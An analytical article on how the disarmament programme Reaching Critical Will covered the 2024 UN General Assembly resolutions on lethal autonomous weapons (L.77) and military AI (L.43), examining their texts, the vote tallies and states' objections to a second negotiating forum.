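# Reaching Critical Will on the 2024 UN resolutions on autonomous weapons and military AI

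## The monitoring group, the committee and the two resolutions

Reaching Critical Will is the disarmament programme of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF), which describes itself as the oldest feminist peace organisation in the world. The programme follows UN disarmament meetings, publishes governments' statements and votes, and campaigns for bans on many kinds of weapon. In October and November 2024 it followed two draft resolutions through the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee. Draft L.77 concerned lethal autonomous weapons systems, which select targets and apply force to them without human intervention. Draft L.43 concerned artificial intelligence in the military domain, a wider field that includes software not used to fire weapons. In December 2024 the Assembly adopted L.77 as resolution 79/62 and L.43 as resolution 79/239. Reaching Critical Will wants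 a treaty banning autonomous weapons. It welcomed the two days of talks provided for in L.77 but thought them far too little.

### Reaching Critical Will and its Monitor

The programme has reported from the First Committee, the UN's disarmament committee, since 2002. In *UN General Assembly First Committee*, Reaching Critical Will says it offers diplomats and campaigners "timely analysis and relevant advocacy". It takes a side in the dispute over autonomous weapons. WILPF was a founding member of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition working to outlaw these weapons, and Reaching Critical Will's *Preventing the development of autonomous weapon systems* lists the programme as a member of the campaign's steering committee. WILPF opposes all war but finds the idea of people handing killing over to a machine especially abhorrent.

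Reaching Critical Will's main publication during the session is the *First Committee Monitor* (2024), which ran to six issues between 4 October and 9 November. Ray Acheson, the programme's director, edited them and wrote the editorials. Reports by topic follow each editorial, and many come from other organisations. Mian (2024) of Princeton University argued in *Nuclear War Effects and Scientific Research* for a new UN study of nuclear war, and Bolton (2024), writing for Pace University's disarmament institute, reported in *Disability and Diplomacy* on a side event. The masthead carries a notice that the views in the Monitor are not necessarily those of the programme or of WILPF. The editorials are the closest it has to an official position, because the director writes them.

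The editorials make no attempt at neutrality. On 12 October, six days before the date on the draft of L.77, Acheson (2024), in *Genocide, Nuclear War, and AI Weapons Aren't Normal. Let's Shut It Down*, urged every state to co-sponsor the resolution and vote for it. Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2024* (2024) lists, for each draft, which governments asked for a vote, which explained their votes, and the count on the whole text and on single paragraphs. Readers who disagree with the editorials can still use this list. The editorials also need checking against the documents. On 26 October, Acheson (2024) wrote in *Fueling Transformation, Not Fire* that L.77 would set up four days of consultations, but the adopted text provides for two.

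Before each session the programme also publishes a book of recommendations for delegates. Catherine Connolly of Stop Killer Robots wrote the chapter on autonomous weapons in the 2024 edition, *First Committee Briefing Book* (Acheson, Asante-Twum and colleagues, 2024). She asked delegations to support a 2024 resolution "mandating treaty negotiations". This was the campaign's initial request, and L.77 fell well short of it.

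### How a draft becomes a resolution, and how Geneva differs

The First Committee is one of six committees among which the General Assembly divides its work each autumn, and every UN member has a vote in it. The committee's report, the UN General Assembly's *General and complete disarmament* (2024), gives the calendar for 2024: general debate from 7 to 17 October, discussion by theme from 18 to 30 October, and decisions on the drafts on 1 November and from 4 to 8 November. One or more governments submit a draft, which gets a number beginning with L, and other governments may add their names as sponsors. If nobody asks for a vote, the committee adopts the draft without one. Otherwise delegations vote on the whole text, and sometimes on particular paragraphs first, so that a government can object to one passage while supporting the rest. A resolution's preambular paragraphs (PP) give the reasons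 for it, and its operative paragraphs (OP) contain what the Assembly decides, requests or recommends.

The First Committee can adopt a draft resolution by majority vote, and the five permanent members of the Security Council have no veto there as they do in the Council. In the same session, the committee adopted a text on regional control of conventional arms with 179 votes in favour, although India voted against it and Israel abstained. No other state voted against. The committee then recommends its texts to the full General Assembly, where the same governments vote again, usually a few weeks later. In 2024 it recommended 77 texts, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office.

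None of these texts binds states. The UN Charter empowers the Assembly to make recommendations on disarmament, so a government that votes for a resolution on autonomous weapons and goes on developing them breaks no law by doing so. The Assembly can, however, direct the UN's own bodies by convening a meeting or commissioning a report from the Secretary-General, and most of the practical content of L.77 and L.43 consists of such instructions. Reaching Critical Will argues that resolutions can also establish standards of behaviour and prepare the ground for treaties, but the same introduction describes the First Committee as a "resolution-generating machine" in which delegations vote on much the same texts year after year.

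The older talks on autonomous weapons take place in Geneva, under different rules. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) restricts or bans particular weapons through separate protocols, and its parties have a Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems. States outside the convention can attend as observers. The group works by consensus, so one government can block a result that all the others want. In the briefing book, Connolly wrote that a small group of states was abusing the consensus rule, which was "essentially being used as a veto". Acheson (2024), in *From the Ashes of the First Committee*, named Russia, which has argued in Geneva for years that existing law is sufficient. Soon after the committee's vote on L.77, Stop Killer Robots complained that the CCW could not even agree on its own rules of procedure.

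Other governments see the arrangement as a strength. Several told the Secretary-General in 2024 that the Geneva group balances humanitarian concerns against states' legitimate interest in self-defence and includes the countries with the most advanced capabilities. Several also stressed that consensus is important in negotiations on international security.

### The first resolution and the Secretary-General's report

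Those replies answer resolution 78/241, the Assembly's first on autonomous weapons, adopted in December 2023 on a draft from Austria. The Assembly asked the Secretary-General, António Guterres, to gather views on the problems these weapons raise and on the role of humans in the use of force. The answers fill most of his report *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024). States told Guterres that they had no agreed definition of the weapons. Several considered existing humanitarian law (the law governing conduct in war) sufficient, and several wanted a new treaty. Some feared that talks outside Geneva would fragment the work, while others valued the Assembly because every state belongs to it. The Arms Control Association's *Guterres Calls for Autonomous Weapons Controls* reports that Stop Killer Robots counted 47 states in favour of some form of prohibition or regulation, with China, India,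 Israel, Japan, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States among those opposed to a treaty or undecided. In the closing section of his report, which gives only his own view, Guterres repeated his call for a legally binding instrument by 2026. It would prohibit systems that function without human control or oversight and cannot comply with humanitarian law, and regulate all the others. Diplomats call this the two-tier approach. Guterres also suggested that states could hold informal consultations on the report.

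### L.77: two days in New York

L.77 took up the smaller suggestion. Austria led it with 27 co-sponsors, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots UN Vote Should Spur Treaty Negotiations* (2024). The main decision in the adopted version, the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024), was to convene two days of "open informal consultations" in New York in 2025. They were open to all member and observer states, international organisations, the Red Cross, campaigners, scientists and industry. They were informal in that the Assembly asked for no report or agreed conclusions and gave participants no mandate to draft a treaty. Participants were to go through the Secretary-General's report, including matters that the Geneva group might not yet have discussed in detail.

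The campaigners are clearer than the resolution about what those matters might be. Acheson's editorial of 12 October listed ethics, dehumanisation, bias, human rights, and use by police and border forces. These fit poorly into the Geneva talks, which centre on armed conflict and humanitarian law. Article 36, another group that favours a treaty, likewise described the two days in *Opportunities after the UNGA Resolution on Autonomous Weapons* as a chance to examine questions that states had not adequately addressed.

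The sponsors tied the consultations closely to Geneva. OP7 required them to proceed "in full complementarity" with the Group of Governmental Experts and in a way that supported its mandate. The Assembly invited the group's chair to brief delegations (OP8) and asked that the consultations follow a session of the group if possible (OP11). It also pressed the group to finish its work "preferably by the end of 2025", although the CCW's parties had given it until their review conference in 2026. These terms could reassure governments worried about a rival forum, but they offered very little to those hoping that New York would take over from Geneva. Klare, in *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions*, described the consultations as intended to advance slow-moving negotiations on a treaty or other agreement. OP7 states a more guarded purpose, which is to further "the international community's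 understanding of the issues involved".

The call for a treaty does appear in PP13, where the Assembly is "noting the repeated calls by the Secretary-General" for urgent negotiations on a binding instrument with prohibitions and regulations. In UN drafting, "noting" expresses neither approval nor disapproval. The drafters used a warmer verb elsewhere in the preamble, "welcoming" the efforts of the Geneva group. They also left out the Secretary-General's date of 2026. Because PP13 is part of the preamble, it doesn't require anyone to act.

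Elsewhere in the preamble, the Assembly affirms that international law applies to autonomous weapons and reaffirms that nobody may use a weapon that cannot comply with humanitarian law. It expresses concern about an arms race, a lower threshold for conflict, and these weapons reaching armed groups, but it also recognises that new technologies could help to protect civilians better in certain circumstances. The Assembly put the subject on its agenda for the following year. According to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025), the First Committee adopted a successor in November 2025 that calls on the CCW's parties to complete the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations".

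### L.43: "responsible" military AI

The Netherlands and South Korea led L.43, a new proposal that year. Its 22 original sponsors included the United States, the United Kingdom and France, none of which sponsored L.77. Austria, Brazil and a few others sponsored both. The draft, the UN General Assembly's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (2024), excludes civilian AI and covers the whole life of a military AI system, from the stage before design through testing, sale and use to decommissioning.

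In OP1, the Assembly affirms that international law, including humanitarian and human rights law, applies to "matters governed by it" throughout that life cycle. This rules out the argument that AI is too new for existing law to cover. The paragraph adds no new rule, and the quoted phrase does not specify which matters the law already governs.

The resolution's central term is "responsible". Responsible application includes AI that is "human-centric, accountable, safe, secure and trustworthy" and that armed forces use in compliance with international law. The sponsors set no test for any of these adjectives, and no paragraph specifies how reliable a system must be or how long a person must have to review its output. The closest is a preambular paragraph that lists steps on "human judgment and control" in the use of force among the safeguards states need, but each state measures its safeguards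 against its existing legal obligations. A ban on any system would not fit this approach. The sponsors wrote of harnessing the benefits of military AI while minimising its risks, and named the protection of civilians as one possible benefit.

The operative verbs are correspondingly mild. The Assembly "encourages" states to assess the implications of military AI and to hold exchanges on its responsible use. It calls on them to help developing countries with knowledge and good practice, "on a voluntary basis". Only the Secretary-General has a firm task, which was to collect views on the opportunities and challenges and report in 2025, with a catalogue of existing and emerging proposals for norms. The request has a "specific focus on areas other than lethal autonomous weapons systems" (OP7), which kept the new inquiry from repeating the previous year's. All of this remained in the version the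 Assembly adopted on 24 December, *UNGA Resolution on AI in the military domain* (2024).

### Which text covers which system

Suppose an army uses two systems in the same town. The first is software that sorts through phone records and drone footage and marks an apartment as a likely command post. An officer reads the entry and orders an air strike. The second is a munition that an operator launches to search a district for armoured vehicles. When its sensors match a shape, it dives at the vehicle, though no one has seen or approved that particular target.

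The software is military AI, but it is not an autonomous weapon under the Red Cross definition, because a person stands between the choice of target and the use of force. It belongs under L.43, whose preamble includes "systems that support military operations". Connolly's chapter in the briefing book gives Israel's use of target-recommending systems in Gaza as a real example. The munition belongs under L.77, but a remotely piloted drone would not, because its operator picks the target and decides when to fire.

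The two fields overlap, but neither contains the other. If the munition uses AI to recognise vehicles, L.43's affirmation of international law applies to it too, though the Assembly asked states to focus their comments on other areas. The Secretary-General's report records the view that an autonomous weapon need not contain any AI. On that view, a weapon that selects and strikes targets with a simple sensor and fixed rules would fall under L.77 alone.

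The officer's role makes the example hard to classify. If the software produces hundreds of targets a day and the officer approves each in a few seconds, a human has intervened, at least formally. Several states told the Secretary-General that nominal input that does not materially affect the selection or engagement of a target is not sufficient. By their standard, the software and the weapon it directs together begin to resemble an autonomous weapon system. However, several states wanted to exclude certain missile defences, which can fire automatically, because they are defensive and their algorithms are deterministic. L.77 contains no definition that would settle either case.

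## How states voted on L.77 and L.43

Both drafts passed by wide margins. The First Committee voted on L.77 on 5 November 2024 and on L.43 the next day, and the full Assembly followed on 2 and 24 December. Reaching Critical Will recorded these totals:

| Vote | Yes | No | Abstain |
|---|---|---|---|
| L.77, First Committee | 161 | 3 | 13 |
| L.77, General Assembly | 166 | 3 | 15 |
| L.43, First Committee | 165 | 2 | 6 |
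| L.43, General Assembly | 159 | 2 | 5 |

Counting abstentions as votes, L.77 won 161 of 177 votes in the committee (91%) and 166 of 184 in the Assembly (90%). L.43 won 165 of 173 in the committee (95%) and 159 of 166 in the Assembly (96%). Its yes votes fell by six as attendance dropped, but no votes stayed at two and abstentions fell by one, so the fall does not point to growing opposition. According to the UN General Assembly's record, 27 of the 193 members did not vote on L.43 in the Assembly, compared with 20 in the committee. The Assembly vote was on Christmas Eve, which probably explains most of the drop in attendance.

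### What the tally leaves out

Russia and Israel asked for the votes on L.77, and Russia, Iran and Israel asked for those on L.43. The programme's list does not show how any state voted, or which of these governments wanted a vote on which paragraph. It records that the United States explained its vote on L.77 "on behalf of a group of states" but does not name the group. Readers who need names have to consult the UN General Assembly's committee report and the UN's roll-call records.

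The programme's committee figures for L.77 and L.43 all match the official report, including those on single paragraphs. For one paragraph of L.9, the text on regional arms control, its tally has 14 abstentions where the official report names four states. Its figure of 141-0-2 for the Assembly vote on OP1 of L.43 is almost certainly missing a digit. Twelve states abstained in the Assembly on PP1, which covers nearly the same ground, and a result of 141-0-12 would bring the votes cast to 153, the same as on OP2, OP5, OP6 and OP7.

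The official records do not always show what a delegation intended. Delegations sometimes vote by mistake. The report lists Norway as voting yes on a paragraph about disarmament and development, but Norway said afterwards that it had meant to abstain. The report contains no such correction for L.77 or L.43. Absences are harder to interpret, because the records do not show whether a delegation stayed away on purpose or had nobody free to send.

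### The states that held out

Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against L.77 in both the committee and the General Assembly. The 13 states that abstained in the committee were China, Estonia, India, Iran, Israel, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Romania, Saudi Arabia, Syria, Türkiye and Ukraine. All of them abstained again in December, according to the UN General Assembly's roll call. Fiji, which had voted yes in the committee, and Nicaragua, which had not voted there on the whole text, also abstained in December.

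Yes votes rose from 161 in committee to 166 in the Assembly, but no state switched to yes from a no or an abstention. Botswana, the Central African Republic, the Republic of the Congo, Eswatini, Grenada and the Seychelles had missed the committee vote and voted yes in the Assembly. Fiji voted yes only in committee, so the net gain was five.

L.43 met less resistance than L.77. The United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*, a press summary of the meeting, lists North Korea and Russia as the two votes against in the committee. Belarus, Ethiopia, Iran, Nicaragua, Saudi Arabia and Syria abstained. Ten states that had abstained on L.77 voted for L.43 the next day, among them China, India, Israel, Türkiye and Ukraine. L.43 does not mention a treaty on autonomous weapons or set up new talks about them, which made it easier for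 these governments to support. The Dutch representative told the committee that over 60 delegations had co-sponsored L.43, more than twice as many as had co-sponsored L.77.

### Was support growing?

The Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons, in 2023, passed 164-5-8 in the committee and 152-4-11 in the Assembly, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024). After the 2024 vote, Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch (2024) spoke of "wide and growing state support", and the organisation called the 166 yes votes a record.

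Higher attendance accounts for the record number of yes votes in 2024. The Assembly voted on 22 December in 2023 and on 2 December in 2024, and the number of states voting rose from 167 to 184. As a share of votes cast, support slipped from 91.0% to 90.2%. The committee votes are easier to compare because 177 delegations voted in both years. Yes votes there fell from 164 to 161 and no votes from five to three, while abstentions rose from eight to 13. Austria also had fewer co-sponsors, down from 42 to 27. Support was wide in both years, but these figures do not show it growing.

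Some states did change position between the two Assembly votes:

- Mali went from no to yes.
- Madagascar, Niger and the United Arab Emirates went from abstaining to yes.
- India went from no to abstaining.
- North Korea went from abstaining to no.
- South Sudan abstained in 2023 and did not vote in 2024.

Eight states that had voted yes or missed the vote in 2023 abstained in 2024: Estonia, Fiji, Latvia, Lithuania, Nicaragua, Poland, Romania and Ukraine. The most striking change in the figures is the abstention of Ukraine and five NATO members in eastern Europe. Russia and Belarus had opposed both resolutions, so by the end of 2024 neither Russia nor Ukraine supported Austria's text.

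### Votes on single paragraphs

The committee voted separately on whether to keep 19 paragraphs of L.77 and 13 of L.43, and kept all 32. The Assembly voted on the same paragraphs in December and kept them too.

A vote on a paragraph does not always predict a vote on the text. Fiji abstained on all 32 paragraphs in the committee and then voted for both drafts. But the paragraph votes do show which passages governments minded. The committee results on some of the most disputed were:

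| Paragraph | Subject | Yes | No | Abstain | Yes share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L.77, PP10 | Conferences held outside the UN | 147 | 5 | 5 | 94% |
| L.77, PP13 | Secretary-General's calls for a treaty | 135 | 2 | 19 | 87% |
| L.77, OP7 | Purpose of the New York consultations | 133 | 3 | 19 | 86% |
| L.77, OP9 | Further terms of the consultations | 131 | 4 | 20 | 85% |
| L.43, OP1 | International law applies to military AI | 142 | 0 | 15 | 90% |
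| L.43, OP7 | Secretary-General to collect views | 144 | 2 | 11 | 92% |

#### The treaty call and the New York talks

Poland and Russia voted against keeping PP13, and 19 states abstained, although the paragraph only notes that the Secretary-General has called for a treaty. The abstaining states included the United States, Australia, Canada, South Korea and South Africa, all of which voted for L.77 as a whole. China, Israel, Ukraine and the three Baltic states also abstained on PP13.

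The consultations drew slightly more resistance than the treaty call. OP7 to OP11 set out their purpose and arrangements, and Belarus, Poland and Russia voted against all five paragraphs. Poland's votes are unexpected because it rarely sides with the other two on security. Seventeen states abstained on all five, including Canada, China, Czechia, Singapore, South Africa, South Korea, Türkiye and Ukraine. Russia had objected to moving the subject out of Geneva a year earlier. The United Nations' *First Committee Report 2023* (2023) records the Russian delegate's complaint that the first resolution sought to undermine what states had created under the CCW.

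India abstained on OP7 but voted for OP8 and OP11, which tie the consultations to the Geneva group. The United States, the United Kingdom and France voted for all five paragraphs.

OP9 had the weakest support of any paragraph in either draft. Israel voted against it, having abstained on the other four, and Italy and Slovenia abstained on it alone. It received 131 yes votes, 30 fewer than the whole text. Eight of the lost votes came from states that supported the whole text but abstained on OP9: Canada, Czechia, Fiji, Italy, Singapore, Slovenia, South Africa and South Korea. The other 22 are the net effect of absences, as 177 delegations voted on the draft but only 155 on the paragraph. Because of these absences, the share of yes votes fell much less than the number did, from 91% to 85%.

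The same caution applies to PP10, which concerns conferences on autonomous weapons that governments had held outside the UN. Belarus, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Syria voted against it, the most votes against any paragraph. But only five states abstained, and 147 voted to keep it. Only one other paragraph of L.77 received more votes in favour. Poland, Romania, Ukraine and the Baltic states all voted yes, so their reservations about L.77 evidently did not extend to meetings outside the UN. Russia and Belarus voted against the paragraphs on both the conferences and the New York talks.

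#### International law and "responsible" AI

In PP2 of L.77, the UN General Assembly affirms that international law applies to autonomous weapons, and lists the UN Charter, humanitarian law, human rights law and international criminal law. India cast the only vote against this paragraph, and 11 states abstained, including South Korea.

In L.43, the equivalent paragraphs, PP1 and OP1, were the most disputed in the draft. The version of PP1 that the UN General Assembly adopted does not include international criminal law in its list of laws. No state voted against either paragraph, but 14 abstained on PP1 and 15 on OP1. India, Algeria, Cuba, Egypt, Ethiopia, Iran and Russia were among the states that abstained on both. Most of these states went on to vote for L.43 as a whole, so they objected to how the sponsors had worded the point, or to what it might later support, but accepted the rest.

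Iran and Russia voted against four paragraphs of L.43, including PP2, which stresses the importance of "responsible application". Eight states abstained on PP2, including Mexico, a sponsor of L.77. The language of responsible use therefore troubled at least one government that wanted the Assembly to do more about autonomous weapons.

Argentina and Israel cast the only votes against OP7, the request for the Secretary-General to gather views and report back, but both voted for the draft as a whole. Russia voted against the draft but abstained on this paragraph.

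### What a yes vote meant

The United States, the United Kingdom and France voted for L.77 in both the committee and the Assembly. In the committee, the United Kingdom and France also supported all 19 paragraphs put to a separate vote. The United States supported 18 and abstained on PP13, the treaty call.

The United States voted for the resolution, which provides for two days of talks, but it did not support a treaty. According to Human Rights Watch, the resolution contains no mandate for negotiations because a small number of states, "notably the United States", vigorously opposed one.

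The United Kingdom, India and Japan all voted to keep PP13, though Stop Killer Robots counted them among the states that opposed a treaty or had not decided. France's vote is no better evidence of support for a treaty. The 135 yes votes on PP13 therefore do not show that 135 governments favour a ban, and the 166 votes for the whole resolution are even weaker evidence.

A government that voted yes could still oppose a later resolution. The United States co-sponsored L.43 and voted for it in the committee in 2024, but opposed its successor a year later (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*).

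## Why the group called the resolutions too weak, and how states answered

Acheson's editorials became harsher about L.77 between early October and 9 November 2024, although the draft probably did not change after Austria submitted it on 17 October. Russia and India, by contrast, thought L.77 did too much, because it opened a second forum for a subject that already had one in Geneva. Acheson said far less about L.43, so readers have to piece together the case against it from the editorials' comments on military AI and on the word "responsible".

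### The editorials from October to November

On 4 October, before the committee met, Acheson's *The Legal and the Just at the UN General Assembly* (2024) reviewed the speeches that presidents and ministers had just given to the Assembly. Only Ireland had explicitly backed Guterres's call for a treaty by the end of 2026, despite what Acheson described as majority support for it in other UN forums.

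Eight days later Acheson supported Austria's text, arguing that consultations would bring more states into the discussion. The replies to the Secretary-General suggested some demand for this, since 58 of the 91 came from states or groups of states. Acheson also argued that delegations could discuss matters beyond armed conflict. Humanitarian law applies only in armed conflict, so human rights law would instead apply to a border force that used an autonomous weapon in peacetime. At this stage Acheson presented the consultations as a complement to the Geneva group.

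By 26 October the draft was official, and Acheson called it "a small step" that was "unfortunately less robust than earlier drafts". Acheson still thought it was worth supporting, because it would help delegations work on the subject outside the CCW, where a decade of talks had led "to no meaningful end". But Acheson said states needed to go far beyond it and negotiate a treaty.

On 9 November, after the vote, Acheson blamed most of the nuclear-armed states, singling out France, the United Kingdom and the United States, for having "managed to significantly water down" the consultations. Acheson still predicted in the editorial that the talks would draw in more delegations and "build momentum" for a prohibition. Reaching Critical Will's *November 2024 E-News* (2024) repeated that prediction almost word for word.

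The wider campaign also became less enthusiastic. In its October statement to the committee, Stop Killer Robots (2024) called the draft "a positive step forward". Klare reports that after the vote, the campaign described the resolution as a "small step" and was disappointed that it did not launch negotiations.

### Who weakened the text, and when

The best evidence that the draft was weakened comes from Alexander Kmentt, the Austrian official responsible for disarmament and a key figure in the drafting, who told Klare that he regretted the two-day limit and the lack of a more explicit focus on regulation. Human Rights Watch had blamed the United States in particular for the missing negotiating mandate. It is fairly clear that Austria wanted more than it got, but much less clear which government removed what, because neither Human Rights Watch nor Acheson quoted an earlier draft. The voting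 record cannot settle this. The United Kingdom and France supported every paragraph put to a separate vote, but they might have done so because they had no objection to the text or because they had already won their changes in private.

According to the United Nations report on the session, Austria submitted L.77 on 17 October and the committee voted on it on 5 November. The report lists a revised version of the preceding draft, L.76, but none of L.77, so the bargaining that weakened L.77 must have taken place mostly or entirely before 17 October. Acheson's stronger language in November was a judgement on who was responsible for the weakening, and it did not follow any further cut to the text.

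These dates also bear on why Acheson's editorial of 26 October mentions four days of consultations when OP9, as UNODA reproduces it, provides for two. No revision is on record, so the draft Acheson was describing almost certainly said two as well. The figure of four may come from a version that Austria circulated earlier, which would fit Kmentt's regret, or it may be a mistake. The November newsletter mistakenly refers to "two informal consultations", whereas the resolution provides for one round lasting two days. Nothing in the official record shows that opponents halved the talks in the last days before the vote, though a reader comparing the editorial with the resolution could easily conclude that they did.

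### What the campaign had asked for

L.77 did not mandate the treaty negotiations that Connolly had requested. In her chapter of the briefing book by Acheson and colleagues, she argued that the time was right for them. By the campaign's count, 124 states supported negotiating a binding instrument. West African governments had called for new binding rules at a conference in Sierra Leone in April 2024. That same month, 144 states attended a conference in Vienna, the largest meeting on the subject outside the UN.

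The Assembly had the power to grant the request. Acheson pointed out on 12 October that the Arms Trade Treaty and the treaty banning nuclear weapons both began in the First Committee. With 124 supporters, Austria might have had the votes.

Other figures in the same chapter suggest less firm support. When the briefing book went to press, only 38 states had endorsed the Vienna chair's summary, which committed them to work urgently for a legal instrument. Austria later found 27 co-sponsors for a much milder text. A government can favour a treaty in principle but be unwilling to start negotiating one in New York without the United States or Russia.

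Acheson would have accepted that risk. In the introduction to the briefing book, Acheson urged delegations to work among the majority on projects that would "circumvent and upend the minority's death projects". The strategy is to make law without the military powers and hope that it eventually constrains them. Acheson's own account of nuclear weapons shows the difficulty, since no nuclear-armed state has joined the treaty that bans them.

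### New York or Geneva

Reaching Critical Will lists ten delegations that explained their votes on L.77, including five that had abstained. The list omits Russia, whose foreign ministry published a long explanation dated 6 November.

#### The objection to a second forum

Russia (2024) accused the sponsors of trying to launch "a parallel discussion track" under the pretext of including more states. It argued that governments had already agreed by consensus, in a set of guiding principles and again at the convention's 2021 review conference, that the CCW was the right place for the subject. It also repeated the argument, which several states had made to the Secretary-General, that talks outside Geneva would add nothing and could make it harder for the CCW group to bring its members' positions together.

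That last point is the most serious. Consensus bargaining depends on each side believing it has to settle with the others. If supporters of a treaty expect a better result in New York, where they have a majority, they have less reason to compromise in Geneva. The states they need to persuade then have less reason to offer anything, because the supporters may take the subject elsewhere anyway.

India (2024) reached a similar conclusion in milder terms. It called parallel processes "a duplication of efforts and resources" and abstained on OP7 and OP9 for that reason. It wanted the Geneva group to keep developing common understandings, particularly on what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon. It voted against PP4 because it thought the paragraph widened the subject by bringing in contentious concepts, and against PP2 because it considered human rights law and international criminal law outside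 the First Committee's business.

Russia also complained that the sponsors switched between "lethal autonomous weapons systems" and "autonomous weapons systems". The resolution does use the first phrase in its title and the second in PP2, where the UN General Assembly affirms that international law applies to these systems. The two phrases could cover different weapons, because without the word "lethal" the subject might extend to systems designed to injure people or to destroy equipment. States that have not agreed on a definition therefore have some reason to object when a resolution uses both.

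The United States, by contrast, supported the New York talks but not the treaty call, so its reservation was about where the talks might lead. Even its allies Canada and South Korea, which had abstained on both points, voted for the resolution and evidently did not see two days of discussion as a serious threat to the Geneva talks.

#### How well the objection holds up

Russia was right that the Geneva group is open to outsiders. At the New York consultations in May 2025, the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador, told states outside the CCW that they were "most welcome to participate in our meetings as an observer", according to the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*. But an observer can speak but has no part in the group's decisions. Austria (2025) called the New York talks an "important bridge" to the CCW at the same meeting, since they might lead more governments to join it or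 attend as observers. If so, the talks could strengthen the Geneva group.

The claim that Geneva already covers everything is weaker. Russia said the Geneva group dealt with the "entire possible range of issues, including legal, technical and military aspects", but then criticised L.77 for its "unwarranted emphasis" on human rights and ethics. India said the group was addressing the full range of concerns, but objected to any mention of human rights law in the resolution. Acheson and Stop Killer Robots wanted the New York talks because human rights and ethics received too little attention elsewhere. The two governments' statements tend to confirm that, because neither wanted these subjects to get more attention.

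Russia had a point about the sponsors' motives. On 12 October, Acheson described the talks as a complement to Geneva, but two weeks later valued them for helping delegations work outside the CCW. Kmentt told Klare that the Geneva group must move to negotiations as soon as possible and that the General Assembly should also generate momentum for regulation. He wanted to keep the Geneva group but put pressure on it. Whether such pressure undermines the group depends largely on how one views its slow pace, which Russia sees as a necessary result of including everyone who matters and Acheson sees as obstruction.

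So far, the predicted harm to the Geneva talks has not appeared. The Geneva group kept meeting, and Stop Killer Robots reported that the group's members developed further common ground in 2025. The United Nations (2026) records ten days of meetings for the group in 2026, in March and from 31 August to 4 September. At the last session, Germany called the chair's draft final report "a very solid basis", according to a United Nations transcript, although delegations were still looking for wording that everyone could accept. The feared parallel track did not last. The 2025 resolution on autonomous weapons mandated no further consultations and only encouraged states to "conduct further exchanges", which Stop Killer Robots regretted. The two days of consultations in New York were too few to draw the subject away from Geneva, and far less than the continuing General Assembly process that Acheson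 had hoped for.

### The comparison with outer space

Acheson's most direct reply to Russia concerned a different resolution, L.7. The United States, Japan and Argentina had submitted it to reaffirm the existing ban on placing weapons of mass destruction in orbit. Acheson (2024) explained in *Multilateralism, Not Militarism* that Russia proposed two amendments. One would have extended the text to "any type of weapons", and the other called for negotiations on legally binding agreements to keep all weapons out of space. The committee rejected both, by 65 votes to 42 and 66 to 41, with 49 abstentions each time.

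In defending its amendments, Russia said that states must not appear ready to "limit themselves to reaffirming already existing international legal norms". Acheson pointed out that Russia had argued for years in Geneva that existing law was sufficient for cluster munitions, incendiary weapons and autonomous weapons, among others, and had blocked work on each of them on that ground. Acheson wrote that Russia either now accepted that disarmament needed new law or was grandstanding. Acheson made a similar charge against France, the United Kingdom and the United States. They had accused Russia of trying to "lock us into the same stagnant debate" on space but, in Acheson's view, were doing the same thing themselves on autonomous weapons.

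This has some force against Russia's claim that existing law is sufficient, but a government could consistently want new rules for weapons in space and not for autonomous weapons. The Outer Space Treaty bans weapons of mass destruction from orbit but does not generally ban other weapons there, which leaves a gap for a new treaty to fill, whereas humanitarian law already applies to every weapon used in war. The government would still have to show that the existing rules work for weapons that choose their own targets, and Russia asserts this in its explanation of vote without arguing for it.

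The comparison does not address the concern about duplicate forums. Russia could be hypocritical about new law and still be right that two sets of talks interfere with each other. India raised the same concern, and Acheson's charge does not apply to India.

Acheson could have used a stronger example, Russia's position on outer space. In the same session, eight governments including Brazil and Egypt proposed merging two UN working groups on outer space, one led by Russia and the other by the United Kingdom. Only Russia and Nicaragua voted against the merger, which 168 states supported. Russia was therefore defending two parallel tracks on space in the same week that it condemned a parallel track on autonomous weapons. Acheson criticised Russia's opposition to the merger in the editorial of 9 November but did not connect it with L.77.

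Even this stronger comparison only shows that Russia applies the principle selectively. The principle also gets some support from the merger debate, where Brazil argued that two groups would cost too much and make it hard for many states to take part. Those are sound reasons to avoid competing bodies that meet for years, but much weaker reasons to oppose a single two-day meeting, which the sponsors planned to hold after a session of the Geneva group if possible.

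### L.43 and the word "responsible"

The editorials of 4, 12 and 26 October and of 2 and 9 November do not mention L.43, and neither does the programme's November newsletter, which lists L.77 and two resolutions on nuclear weapons as important results of the session. Acheson opposed military AI in general. The first editorial names it alongside autonomous weapons as an impending danger, and on 26 October Acheson asked states to address the growing use of AI in weapons, military operations, policing and border enforcement. But these passages contain no voting recommendation on L.43 and no assessment of its content.

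Acheson's most relevant argument to L.43 was about nuclear weapons. Governments that own them call themselves responsible and their rivals irresponsible, as though some of these weapons were harmless. Acheson replied that "every nuclear-armed state is reckless" and quoted Mexico's remark that there is no such thing as "responsible nuclear rhetoric". Acheson added that delegations use the same talk of "realism and responsibility" on most other subjects before the committee. The same objection to L.43 would be that promising responsible use assumes that armed forces should use the technology. Mexico's abstention on the paragraph about "responsible application" suggests a related concern.

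Russia used much the same argument about space. It called the British-led idea of "responsible behaviours" there "outright damaging" because it would open the way to placing weapons in space. Acheson quoted this on 9 November but did not mention the similarity.

The objection is strongest for weapons that select and attack people, because a ban on them is a real alternative. It is harder to apply to all military AI, which includes software that plans supply routes or predicts when an engine will fail. Few people would want to ban such software, and asking armed forces to use it responsibly is reasonable enough. The vagueness of "responsible" in L.43 matters most for software that recommends targets, which falls between these two cases.

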